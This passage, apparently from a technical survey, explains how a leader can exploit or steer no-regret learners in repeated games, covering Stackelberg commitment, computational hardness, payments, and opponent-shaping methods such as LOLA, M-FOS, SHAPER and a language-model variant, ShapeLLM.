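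swap regret = max over π of Σ u(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

The function π assigns a replacement to each action. It may assign the same replacement to every action, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret. Multiplicative weights does not keep swap regret low in every game, but Blum and Mansour showed how to convert any no-regret algorithm into one that does.

A learner is mean-based if it almost never plays an action that has earned clearly less than another so far. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) define this as playing an action with probability at most γ whenever its total payoff so far trails another's by more than γT, where T is the number of rounds and γ approaches zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights and several other popular no-regret rules are mean-based.

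### Reaching the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues prove that a leader can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, even without knowing which no-regret rule the learner uses. They assume that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. An action is weakly dominated if some mixture of the learner's other actions does at least as well against every move by the leader.

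1. Find the best commitment. For each of the learner's actions, a linear program finds the mixture that pays the leader most among those to which that action is a best response. The leader takes the best of these mixtures.
2. Remove ties. The learner is often indifferent between two actions at this mixture, and one of them may be bad for the leader. A slight shift in the mixture makes the desired action strictly better.
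3. Play the shifted mixture in every round.

Each time the learner plays any other action, its expected regret now rises by at least a fixed amount. Its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the share of rounds in which it plays other actions shrinks toward zero.

In chicken, the leader can skip the second step. It always defects, and the learner loses 0.5 whenever it defects too. Over 30,000 rounds, the bound on multiplicative weights allows an expected regret of about 720, so the learner defects at most about 1,440 times on average. That is less than 5% of rounds, and the leader averages at least 3.38 of a possible 3.5. (In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a dominated action, but the leader can reach its Stackelberg value of 1 simply by defecting.)

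The guarantee fails with several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a counterexample with two learners in which the leader gets strictly less than its Stackelberg value. That value is calculated by assuming that the followers reach a Nash equilibrium among themselves, but no-regret learners don't always reach one. The leader can still guarantee a value calculated by assuming that the followers play a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal may coordinate their actions.

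### Taking more than the Stackelberg value

A leader can do much better against some mean-based learners by changing its play during the game. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game, in which the leader picks the row. The payoff of 0.1 stands in for a quantity that shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
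| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's preferred outcome is to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which gives it a payoff of 2. But if the leader commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the leader gets −2. With any other commitment, the leader averages at most 0 whatever the learner does, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest score, breaking ties in the leader's favour. The leader plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second.

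| Rounds | Leader plays | Learner plays | Leader's payoff per round | Learner's payoff per round | Scores afterwards (Left, Middle, Right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 0.1 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −1 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

The leader earns 900 in total, or 0.9 per round, and its average approaches 1 in longer games. Against a learner that randomises, as multiplicative weights does, the leader loses some payoff while two scores are close, but Deng and colleagues prove that this loss per round becomes negligible as the game gets longer.

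The leader earns nothing in the first 500 rounds, but they give Middle such a bad record that the learner avoids it for the rest of the game, even though Middle is the best response to Bottom. The plan relies on the game ending on time. If it continued and the leader kept playing Bottom, the learner would switch to Middle, and from then on the learner would get 1 per round and the leader −2.

The learner gains 50 in the first phase, loses 50 in the second and gets nothing in the third, so its total is zero. It has no external regret, because none of its three actions, played in every round, would have earned more than zero. But its swap regret is large. The leader played Bottom in all 450 rounds in which the learner played Right, so the learner would have earned 450 more by playing Middle in those rounds.

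Deng and colleagues generalise this example into a control problem. A mean-based learner responds only to the differences between its actions' scores, so with N actions its state is a point in N − 1 dimensions. Each action has a region where its score is highest, and the leader's moves push the point through these regions. In the example, the leads of Left and Middle over Right start at (0, 0), move to (50, −500) and end at (−450, 0), on the border of Middle's region.

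The leader can replace everything it plays within one region with the average of those plays without changing its payoff or the learner's final state, so it only has to plan where to cross the borders between regions. Deng and colleagues conjecture that the best plan has at most N stages or repeats a pattern of at most N stages. They leave open how to compute that plan.

### Learners that cap the leader's payoff

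Against a learner with no swap regret, the leader cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value per round in the long run. Across the rounds in which the learner plays a given action, the leader's average play is a mixed strategy. The learner's action must be nearly a best response to that strategy, since otherwise the learner could gain by switching to another action in all those rounds. The leader therefore earns no more per round than it could by committing to the mixed strategy, which is at most its Stackelberg value.

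Deng and colleagues show that the same cap applies to every no-regret learner with two actions. Such a learner can swap actions in three ways: replace the first with the second, replace the second with the first, or exchange them. Low external regret rules out a large gain from either replacement. The gain from exchanging the actions is the sum of these two gains, so it must be small too.

In the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and assurance, a leader reaches its Stackelberg value by repeating a single action. Elaborate steering plans help only when the learner has at least three actions. A designer worried about such plans can choose a learner with no swap regret, which also gives opponents the smallest menu of outcomes of any no-regret algorithm.

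### What the learner gets

A no-regret learner's long-run average payoff can't fall below its security level, because against any mixture of the leader's moves, some single action earns at least that much. It isn't guaranteed anything more. In the three-action example, the learner can secure 0 by always playing Right, and it got 0. It didn't benefit from the leader's extra payoff, and it would have averaged 0.1 if both players had stuck to Top and Left, an equilibrium of the one-round game.

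*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) cites a more practical example from auctions. Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller who repeatedly offers an item to a mean-based buyer can take almost the entire gain from trade.

The Stackelberg outcome helps only the leader in chicken, as when Bully plays a Q-learner, but it helps both players in assurance. The leader in assurance may first have to accept a loss, though, if the learner has a long memory of defection. Suppose that both players have defected for 1,000 rounds, so that a mean-based learner's score for defecting is 1,000 ahead. This lead shrinks by 1 each time the leader cooperates, so the leader has to cooperate alone for about 1,000 rounds, getting 0 instead of 1, before the learner joins in. The leader then gets 2 more per round than under mutual defection and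 recovers its loss after another 500 rounds. The learner gains throughout, since it gets 2 instead of 1 even while it is still defecting.

In the prisoner's dilemma, no sequence of moves by the leader makes a mean-based learner cooperate for long. The learner's score for defecting rises by 2 more than its score for cooperating when the leader cooperates, and by 1 more when the leader defects, so the gap grows by at least 1 every round. With η = 0.1, a learner using multiplicative weights cooperates at most about seven times on average, however long the game lasts.

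Threats fail, as they do with the memoryless Q-learner, because the update rule treats the leader's moves as unaffected by the learner's own. If the leader punishes a defection by defecting, the learner only records that defecting was also the better reply to defection.

### Paying the learner to cooperate

A payment can steer a learner in cases where a threat can't, because the payment arrives in the same round as the action it rewards and so raises that action's score.

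In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader could always defect and pay the learner p whenever it cooperates. The learner then gets p for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so any p above 1 makes cooperating the better choice. The leader keeps 5 − p, which is better than mutual defection as long as p is below 4. With a payment of 2, the leader gets 3 and the learner gets 2. The leader would do worse by cooperating itself and paying the learner to do the same, because it would have to pay more than 2 to outweigh the learner's gain from defecting, leaving itself with less than 1.

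This arrangement benefits both players, but a selfish leader would pay barely more than 1 and keep almost 4. It also requires a payment in every round.

In other games, a mediator can steer several no-regret learners to a chosen equilibrium by paying them for certain actions, while its average payment per round approaches zero (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023, *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*). The mediator watches the learners and knows the game and a bound on their regret, but not their learning rules.

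With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the mediator pays a player that has done its part of the target equilibrium

α + 1 if any other player has not done its part, and α otherwise.

Here α is a small bonus. The extra 1 compensates a player for playing its target action when someone else does not. Together, the two payments make the target action at least α better than any alternative, whatever the other players do.

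In the assurance game, where the highest payoff is 3, the insurance is also 3. A player that cooperates gets 3 + α whether or not the other cooperates, while a player that defects gets at most 2, so neither has reason to doubt that the other will cooperate. Once both cooperate, the mediator pays no insurance, only α to each player. Both players end up with 3 instead of the 1 from mutual defection.

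A larger bonus α moves the learners faster but costs more. Zhang and colleagues set α proportional to the square root of the regret per round. If regret grows like the square root of T, the average payment and the distance from the target both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. The total payment keeps growing, roughly as T^(3/4).

No fixed total budget is enough for every game. Suppose the players are in a bad equilibrium. To move them, the mediator must offer enough to make leaving worthwhile, and each offer they accept uses part of the budget. Once the money runs out, the bad equilibrium is stable again, and the players can return to it and stay there for the rest of the game without building up much regret.

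Payments can shrink only if the target is an equilibrium of the one-round game. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, because each player could gain 2 by defecting. To sustain it, the mediator would have to pay each player at least 2 in every round. These payments would total at least 4 per round, which is as much as mutual cooperation adds to the players' combined payoff.

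The mediator also needs to see enough of what the players do. In games with several moves, it may see only the moves the players made, not what they would have done in situations that didn't arise. Zhang and colleagues prove that in this case no fixed limit on the payment per round works for every game. If the limit can grow with the number of rounds T, steering is possible again, but the average payment shrinks only as T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

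Receiving a payment never hurts a player, but the mediator chooses which outcome to steer the players toward. In chicken, it could steer them to an equilibrium that favors one player as cheaply as it steers them to cooperation in the assurance game.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

Computing the Stackelberg commitment is easy, because it only requires solving one linear program for each of the learner's actions. Finding the best plan against a particular learning rule is much harder, even if the leader can predict the learner perfectly.

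Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, proved an early result of this kind for a learner that always plays the action with the highest score. Unless P = NP, which few researchers expect, no efficient method can come arbitrarily close to the leader's best total. The result is limited because this learner is predictable and therefore lacks the no-regret guarantee. The proof also showed only that distinguishing a total of T from one of T − 1 is hard, and a difference of 1 hardly matters to the leader in a long game.

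Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, removed both weaknesses. They showed that no efficient method can guarantee the leader a total payoff within cT of the best plan against multiplicative weights, where T is the number of rounds and c is a positive constant. The leader therefore loses a fixed amount per round, however long the game lasts. Their proof translates a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which every distance is 1 or 2, into a repeated game.

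Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners. They also made the leader's task easier by letting the leader randomise in every round and comparing it only with the best plan that doesn't randomise, but the task is still intractable.

The proof turns a network of points, some of them linked, into a game. In this game, the leader gains from a point in two stages. It first spends many rounds raising the score of a learner's action associated with that point, then collects a payoff in each round until the score has fallen back. The first stage sets up later payoffs, as playing Top does in the three-action game.

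If the leader prepares two linked points, the score of an "alarm" action also rises, and the learner plays that action instead of the profitable one. The leader's total therefore depends on how many unlinked points it can find. Finding a large set of unlinked points is NP-hard, even approximately. Randomising lets the leader prepare several points at once, but Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show how to extract a set of unlinked points from any sufficiently profitable plan.

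These are worst-case results about specially constructed games in which the number of actions grows with the length of the game, so we can infer little from them about small games. In the three stage games, the Stackelberg commitment is the best plan against a no-regret learner, up to a negligible loss per round. Planning is also easy when the players' interests are directly opposed, because the leader can best-respond to the learner's current mixed strategy in each round and fall short of the best plan by at most the learner's regret.

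The hardness results do little to protect a learner, because a leader can exploit it without finding the best plan. Even the very simple two-phase plan against the three-action learner leaves the learner with no more than its security level.

### When the learner's payoffs are unknown

All these plans require the leader to know the learner's payoffs. A leader that does not know them could try different mixtures and observe the learner's responses, but a mean-based learner responds to the whole history of the game, not only to the latest mixture. The leader may have to play a new mixture long enough to outweigh all earlier play before it can see how the learner responds to that mixture. If each test has to be as long as all the earlier ones together, the game doubles in length with every test, and 20 more tests make it about a million times as long.

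*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) describes a game in which finding the Stackelberg commitment against mean-based no-regret learners requires a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions. Against any learner with no swap regret, the same game requires only a polynomial number. Such a learner is therefore easier to lead to the Stackelberg outcome, though it is also harder to exploit for more than the Stackelberg payoff.

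A leader that knows only that the learner is no-regret may be unable to reach its Stackelberg value, even with unlimited time. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games with the same payoffs for the leader and different payoffs for the learner. Whatever method the leader uses, there is some no-regret learner against which it reaches its Stackelberg value in one game but falls short by a fixed amount per round in the other. The learner can hide its payoffs because a no-regret learner is still allowed a small amount of regret.

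The leader can do better if it knows more about the learner's update rule. The paper shows how to recover enough of the learner's payoffs in two cases. In one, the learner has two actions and always shifts towards the one with the higher payoff. If the learner moves towards cooperating while the leader holds a mixture fixed, cooperating must give the learner a higher payoff against that mixture. By testing different mixtures, the leader can gradually find the one that makes the learner indifferent. In the assurance game, the learner is indifferent when the leader cooperates half the time.

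In the other case, the learner uses a family of rules related to multiplicative weights, with known settings. The size of each change then also gives information about the learner's payoffs. Under multiplicative weights with η = 0.1, if the odds of cooperating rise by about 10.5% after a round, cooperating would have given the learner a payoff 1 higher than defecting in that round.

Once the estimates are accurate enough, the leader commits to a mixed strategy that would still produce the desired response if the estimates were slightly wrong. If the share of the game spent on testing shrinks to zero, the leader's long-run average payoff approaches its Stackelberg value.

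These methods reveal only the differences between the learner's payoffs for its own actions. If the payoffs for both of the learner's actions fell by 5 whenever the leader cooperated, the difference between them would stay the same and the learner would behave as before, but it would now be better off when the leader defects. A leader can therefore learn enough to steer a learner without finding out whether the steering helps the learner. To check for mutual benefit, the leader needs information from outside the learner's updates.

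Outside information may also save time. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) study a leader that receives advice from a machine-learning model, either as a prediction of the learner's payoff table or as a simulator that predicts the learner's next move. They measure an error in the advice by how much it lowers the leader's payoff.

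For example, suppose the leader has the payoffs of chicken and is advised that the learner does too, but the learner actually has those of the prisoner's dilemma. The leader commits to defecting and gets 1, because this learner always defects. Committing to cooperate would have given the leader 1.5, so the error is 0.5. A wrong prediction that leads to an equally good commitment counts as no error.

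Handina and colleagues prove that a leader with a sufficiently accurate simulator can find a near-optimal commitment in a polynomial number of interactions against several classes of no-regret learner, including some that would otherwise require exponentially many. The result applies to games that have a unique best commitment and in which no relevant response of the learner is confined to a tiny range of the leader's mixed strategies.

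Handina and colleagues show that a leader with unreliable advice can't, in general, guarantee both a payoff near its Stackelberg value when the advice is accurate and no regret when it is wrong. The leader can still guarantee at least its payoff in some coarse correlated equilibrium, the kind of outcome that no-regret learners reach on average when they play each other. This is a weak guarantee in games with a bad equilibrium. For example, mutual defection meets it in the assurance game.

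## Training an agent to shape its opponent's learning

To plan against a learner, a leader must know the payoffs and track the learner's scores from round to round. This is difficult in larger games, where each policy is a neural network with thousands of parameters or more, and cooperating or defecting once may take a long sequence of moves. Opponent shaping uses training instead of planning. A shaper improves its policy through experience, like any reinforcement learner, but its objective accounts for how its behaviour affects what the opponent learns.

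Researchers have built shapers in two ways. Some methods calculate the opponent's next learning step and adjust the shaper's policy to make that step more favourable to the shaper. Others let the opponent learn for many steps and train the shaper on its own total payoff over all of them. Both normally maximise only the shaper's payoff, so they do not ensure that the opponent gains.

### Looking one learning step ahead

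The first method of this kind was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed for agents that learn by following gradients. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two players' policies, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) their expected total payoffs. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction ∇₁V₁, which increases V₁ fastest while θ₂ stays fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase its payoff after the opponent's next update:

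V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ is the step that a naive opponent with step size η would take. This step depends on θ₁, because what pays the opponent depends on how the shaper plays. If the step is small, the shaper's payoff after it is approximately

V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁.

The gradient of this expression with respect to θ₁ has three terms:

∇₁V₁ + (∇₁∇₂V₁) Δθ₂ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁.

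- The own-payoff term, ∇₁V₁, is the naive learner's gradient.
- The anticipation term, (∇₁∇₂V₁) Δθ₂, adjusts that gradient to where the opponent is about to be. It prepares for the opponent's step without trying to change it.
- The shaping term, η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁, multiplies two effects. ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how a change in the shaper's policy alters the opponent's step, and ∇₂V₁ is how much the shaper gains from a change in the opponent's policy.

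Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation term to focus on shaping, but some later versions restored it. The shaping term generalizes the dq/dp effect that two naive learners ignore as they learn to defect against each other.

A small example shows how the shaping term can produce reciprocity. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, suppose the shaper cooperates with probability a after the follower cooperated and b after it defected. The follower cooperates with probability q in every round, so the shaper cooperates in a share b + (a − b)q of rounds. The follower's average payoff changes with q at the rate

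−1 − b + (a − b)(4 − 2q).

If a, b and q all start at one half, this slope is −1.5, so the follower begins to cooperate less. The slope rises by 3 per unit of a and falls by 4 per unit of b. The shaper gains 3.5 per unit of cooperation from the follower. With η at 0.1, the two forces on the shaper's policy are as follows.

| Shaper's probability of cooperating | Own-payoff term | Shaping term | Sum |
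|---|---|---|---|
| After the follower cooperated (a) | −0.75 | 0.1 × 3 × 3.5 = 1.05 | 0.30 |
| After the follower defected (b) | −0.75 | 0.1 × (−4) × 3.5 = −1.40 | −2.15 |

A naive learner would lower the probabilities a and b at the same rate. The shaper raises a and lowers b, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. It raises a only if η is more than about 0.07, because at smaller values the follower's predicted response is too small to outweigh the immediate gain from defecting.

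The example depends on the shaper's memory. If the shaper cooperated with the same probability p after every outcome, the follower's slope would be −(1 + p). The shaper would then only make the follower defect sooner by cooperating more, and the shaping term would also push the shaper towards defection. The follower must also respond to its whole long-run payoff, including the effect of the shaper's reactions, which a memoryless Q-learner doesn't do because it compares only immediate rewards.

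### What LOLA achieved

Foerster and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for defecting alone and −3 for cooperating alone. The security level is therefore −2. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each outcome of the previous round. Because these policies are simple, the agents could calculate their payoffs and gradients exactly.

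Over 50 training runs, two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time. This was important because the LOLA agents learned to reciprocate by pursuing their own payoffs, whereas earlier agents, such as Lerer and Peysakhovich's, were designed to reciprocate.

A LOLA agent paired with a naive learner averaged −1.28, and the naive learner averaged −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners paired together, which each got −1.99 in the same tests, although the LOLA agent gained more. The naive learner could have done even better by using LOLA itself, since two LOLA agents averaged −1.04. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that expected its opponent to use LOLA. It got −1.17 against a LOLA agent, so the extra level of prediction did not improve on LOLA.

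Most games don't allow exact gradients, so a second version of LOLA estimated them from batches of 4,000 simulated games. It averaged −1.17 in the prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues also applied it to the Coin Game, a grid game in which a player earns a point for any coin it picks up, but the other player loses two points if the coin is in that other player's colour. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were in their own colour. The share fell to about 60% when the agents had to estimate each other's parameters from observed moves.

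LOLA requires the shaper to know or estimate the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. It also uses the gradient of the opponent's gradient, which is noisy when estimated from samples, and it accounts for only the immediate effect of one update.

### Two agents that each expect the other to yield

LOLA's prediction is wrong when the opponent is also a LOLA agent. In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) constructed a game in which this mistake hurts both players. Two people sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and push the pedals with forces x and y. The first tries to minimise the loss (x + y)² − 2x, and the second (x + y)² − 2y. Each prefers to pedal forwards, but both lose if their forces don't roughly cancel out.

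The first player's loss changes with x at the rate 2(x + y) − 2, and the second player's loss changes with y at the same rate. This rate is 0 when x + y = 1, so two naive learners stop changing their forces there. If they are pushing equally hard at that point, each has a loss of 0.

Two LOLA agents with a look-ahead step of 0.1 settle elsewhere:

1. The first player expects the second to change y by −0.1 × [2(x + y) − 2]. For every unit of force it adds, it therefore expects the second player to take back 0.2.
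2. It expects the total force after that change to be 0.8(x + y) + 0.2, and minimises the square of this total minus 2x.
3. The slope of this loss is 1.6 times the expected total, minus 2. It is zero when the expected total is 1.25.
4. The actual total is then (1.25 − 0.2)/0.8 = 1.3125. The second player makes the same calculation and also stops there.

Neither player takes the step that the other expected, so the total stays at about 1.31. If they push equally hard, each loses 1.3125² − 1.3125, or about 0.41, instead of 0. These figures use the exact payoff after the predicted step. With the first-order approximation that Letcher and colleagues used, the total is 1.33 and the average loss is 4/9, which matches their simulations. A smaller look-ahead step would reduce the error, but in their set-up it would also slow learning.

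Against a real naive learner, the same prediction would be correct and would greatly benefit the LOLA agent. The total would settle near 1.12, which is too high for the naive learner and too low for the LOLA agent. So the LOLA agent would keep pushing harder while the naive learner kept backing off, and the naive learner's loss would grow without limit.

The same problem has worse results in Chicken. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) tested LOLA in a version of the game where each player scores −100 for a crash. A LOLA agent scored 0.94 per round against a naive learner, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each because both kept driving straight.

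### Three repairs

Letcher and colleagues began their repair with LookAhead, a 2010 rule that has the anticipation term but not the shaping term. LookAhead agents settle at the right total in the tandem game, but they mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) adds the shaping term back with a weight between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every update. SOS lowers the weight when the shaping term opposes LookAhead's direction, and towards zero as the naive gradients become small.

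LOLA gets stuck in the tandem game at a point where the shaping term exactly cancels the LookAhead step. At that point SOS, with the settings used in the tests, halves the shaping term, so half of the LookAhead step remains and both players ease off. In the simulations, SOS reached the correct total with an average loss of 0, and it played tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma about as often as LOLA did. Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges to a stable equilibrium if it starts close to one and the learning rate is small enough.

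SOS limits the damage from the wrong prediction without correcting the prediction. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, tried to correct it. An agent could assume that its opponent uses LOLA, or that the opponent assumes this of it, and so on, but in the tandem game with a look-ahead step of 1, these predictions diverge instead of settling down. COLA instead looks directly for two update rules, f₁ and f₂, that predict each other correctly:

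f₁ = −α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = −α ∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂).

Here L₁ and L₂ are the players' losses, and α is the look-ahead step. Each rule is a neural network, and training reduces the difference between the two sides of each equation.

Letcher and colleagues suggested that LOLA might miss the stable equilibria in the tandem game because its predictions are inconsistent. Willi and colleagues prove that making the predictions consistent doesn't solve the problem. For example, under one consistent pair of rules with α at 0.1, each player expects the other to take back about 0.15 for every unit it adds. The players settle at a total of about 1.17 and lose 0.20 each, about half of LOLA's loss. Each player still pushes too hard because it expects the other to respond within the same update, although they update simultaneously.

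COLA's main advantage is that it works with a wider range of look-ahead steps. At high look-ahead settings in chicken, agents trained with SOS and first-order LOLA crashed, while those trained with COLA swerved. In a bargaining game where one player proposes to split $10 either equally or 8 to 2, COLA was the only method that consistently reached the equal split at high settings. At low settings, every method reached the unequal split.

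The third repair addresses LOLA's dependence on how a policy is represented. A program can store a follower's probability of cooperating, p, either directly or as the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The follower behaves the same either way, but LOLA predicts different learning steps. Using the log-odds multiplies the predicted change in p by about [p(1 − p)]², which is one sixteenth at p = 0.5 and about one ten-thousandth at p = 0.99. A programming choice could therefore determine whether a shaper treats a follower as easy or almost impossible to influence.

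*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduces POLA, which limits how much each player's behaviour changes in one update, instead of how much its parameters change. Each player chooses the policy that does best after the opponent's update, minus a penalty for changing its own behaviour, and assumes that the opponent does the same. The paper proves that the ideal version of this update doesn't depend on how the policies are parameterised. A shaper that knows its opponent only from observed moves can therefore represent the opponent's policy in any convenient way. However, each ideal update requires solving an optimisation problem, whereas LOLA, a first-order approximation of POLA, only requires calculating a gradient.

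### Training on the opponent's whole learning process

All of these methods calculate the opponent's next step. Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's learning as part of the shaper's environment. Its training consists of trials:

1. Start with a new opponent that has a random policy.
2. Play an episode, meaning one complete run of the underlying game.
3. Let the opponent update its policy with its own learning rule, and let the shaper choose a policy for the next episode.
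4. Repeat the last two steps many times, adding up the shaper's payoffs.
5. Update the parameters that determine the shaper's choices so that the total over a trial increases.

The shaper has a reason to accept an early loss if doing so makes the opponent more cooperative later in the trial. The designer can use any standard training method for the last step. The shaper doesn't need the opponent's payoffs or a formula for its learning rule, but it needs many practice opponents that learn like those it will meet.

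Two related methods have simpler designs. The Good Shepherd (*The Good Shepherd*, 2022) appeared at about the same time as M-FOS. Khan, Willi and colleagues later simplified M-FOS into SHAPER in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2024). They distinguish two kinds of memory. History is what has happened in the current episode, which a shaper needs in order to reward or punish. Context is how the opponent has changed over the trial, which shows whether it is still learning.

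| Method | What the shaper observes | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS in small games | Both players' policies in the last episode | Its whole policy for the next episode |
| M-FOS in larger games | The moves of the last episode, and the current episode as it unfolds | A signal that adjusts a second network, which picks the moves |
| Good Shepherd | The current state, which in repeated games usually shows the last round | The next move, by the same policy throughout the trial |
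| SHAPER | The current episode and everything before it in the trial | The next move |

SHAPER is a single recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next in its internal state. It keeps this state from episode to episode and clears it only when a new trial begins.

The main drawback of this approach is that the shaper gets one total payoff for each complete course of an opponent's learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lu and colleagues used 100 opponent updates per trial and a batch of 4,096, so each round of training for the shaper required about 410,000 opponent updates. This was feasible because they could calculate the payoffs exactly. In the Coin Game, they reduced the trial to 16 opponent updates and the episode to 16 moves. With a batch of 512, each trial still required about 131,000 moves.

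Long trials also make it hard to tell which of the shaper's moves led to its success. Khan and colleagues therefore trained SHAPER with evolution strategies, which try random variations of the shaper's parameters and shift towards those that earn the highest total reward. In one of their games, M-FOS earned 15.49 per episode when they trained it this way and only 7.42 with ordinary reinforcement learning. Some other methods, such as Advantage Alignment, avoid long trials and use estimates of value instead. Others, such as learning-aware policy gradients (covered in the section on two leaders), use long trials differently.

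### What happened to the opponents

The following results are for naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2. The first four rows are for games of unlimited length with discounting, and the others are for games with a fixed number of rounds.

| Shaper | Shaper's payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| M-FOS trained with reinforcement learning | −0.51 | −2.14 |
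| M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm | −0.75 | −1.69 |
| None (two naive learners) | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| M-FOS | −0.6 | −2.3 |
| SHAPER | −0.1 | −2.8 |
| None (two naive learners) | −2.0 | −2.0 |

In three of these pairings, the naive learner got less than its security level of −2, which it could have guaranteed by always defecting. This can happen because each update moves the naive learner only part of the way towards a best response, and the shaper can change its own policy in the meantime. A follower that plays a best response to an extortionate strategy always gets at least its security level.

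M-FOS used this delay in two stages. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner had become cooperative, then alternated between an extortionate policy and outright defection, so the naive learner kept adjusting to a policy that M-FOS was about to abandon. When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and play a nearly exact best response, M-FOS found a strategy close to zero-determinant extortion and earned −0.71 instead of −0.51.

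The Good Shepherd can't exploit the delay in this way because it follows the same policy throughout a trial. Like Godfather, it has to offer an arrangement that is still attractive once the follower has adapted. Its opponent did almost as well as it did. SHAPER can change its behaviour as the opponent changes. In one test, Khan and colleagues stopped the opponent's learning after two episodes. SHAPER responded by defecting, whether or not the opponent's final policy was cooperative, and earned −0.8 per round, compared with −1.25 for a version without context.

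M-FOS also exploited LOLA, but only with one training method. The genetic algorithm found a policy that earned −0.73 and left the LOLA agent with −2.09. With reinforcement learning, the two ended up close to mutual cooperation, at −1.03 and −1.02. The LOLA agent's payoff therefore depended on how thoroughly the shaper's designer had searched for ways to exploit it. (Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS agents against each other, starting with naive opponents and gradually replacing them. These agents averaged −1.01.)

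The followers did much better in "IPD in the Matrix", a larger grid game. Players walk around collecting Cooperate and Defect coins, and when two players with coins interact, each player's mix of coins determines its probability of cooperating. For example, a player with one Cooperate coin and three Defect coins cooperates 25% of the time.

| Shaper | Shaper's payoff per episode | Naive learner's payoff per episode |
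|---|---|---|
| None (two naive learners) | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| M-FOS trained with evolution strategies | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| SHAPER | 22.44 | 21.49 |

All three shapers made both players better off than two naive learners, which is the stricter standard for mutual benefit. SHAPER did this partly by picking up nearly all the coins early in a trial, especially the Defect coins, so that its opponent mostly found Cooperate coins and learned to rely on them. By the end of the trial, about 40% of SHAPER's coins and 60% of its opponent's were Cooperate coins, compared with about 10% for naive learners.

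The two players can interact only after both have picked up a coin. A shaper therefore earns nothing from an opponent that has not learned to take part, which gives it a selfish reason to help the opponent learn. This may explain some of the difference from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where an opponent has to play every round however badly it does. SHAPER also exploited its opponents in the Coin Game, although that game is a flawed test of shaping (see the section on testing).

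Training against naive learners doesn't prepare a shaper to play other shapers. In "IPD in the Matrix", two copies of the Good Shepherd earned 0 each when they played each other. SHAPER and the Good Shepherd earned 28.61 and 20.23 respectively, while SHAPER and M-FOS earned only 7.32 and 5.08.

### Shaping a language model

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this approach to large language models. Their method, ShapeLLM, stores the shaper's memory as text in its prompt, because standard language models lack a recurrent network's internal state. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model with about two billion parameters.

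Both players were copies of the model. Each received a description of the game and chose an action by generating a single token, such as "C" or "D". A player that generated any other token received a penalty. The naive learner also received the outcome of the last round in its prompt, and updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper's prompt included the last outcome too, along with a running count of each outcome in the trial, such as how often both players had cooperated. The shaper updated its parameters only after five episodes, by which time it had observed the effects of several of its opponent's updates. Each trial ran five games in parallel, for a total of 500 rounds.

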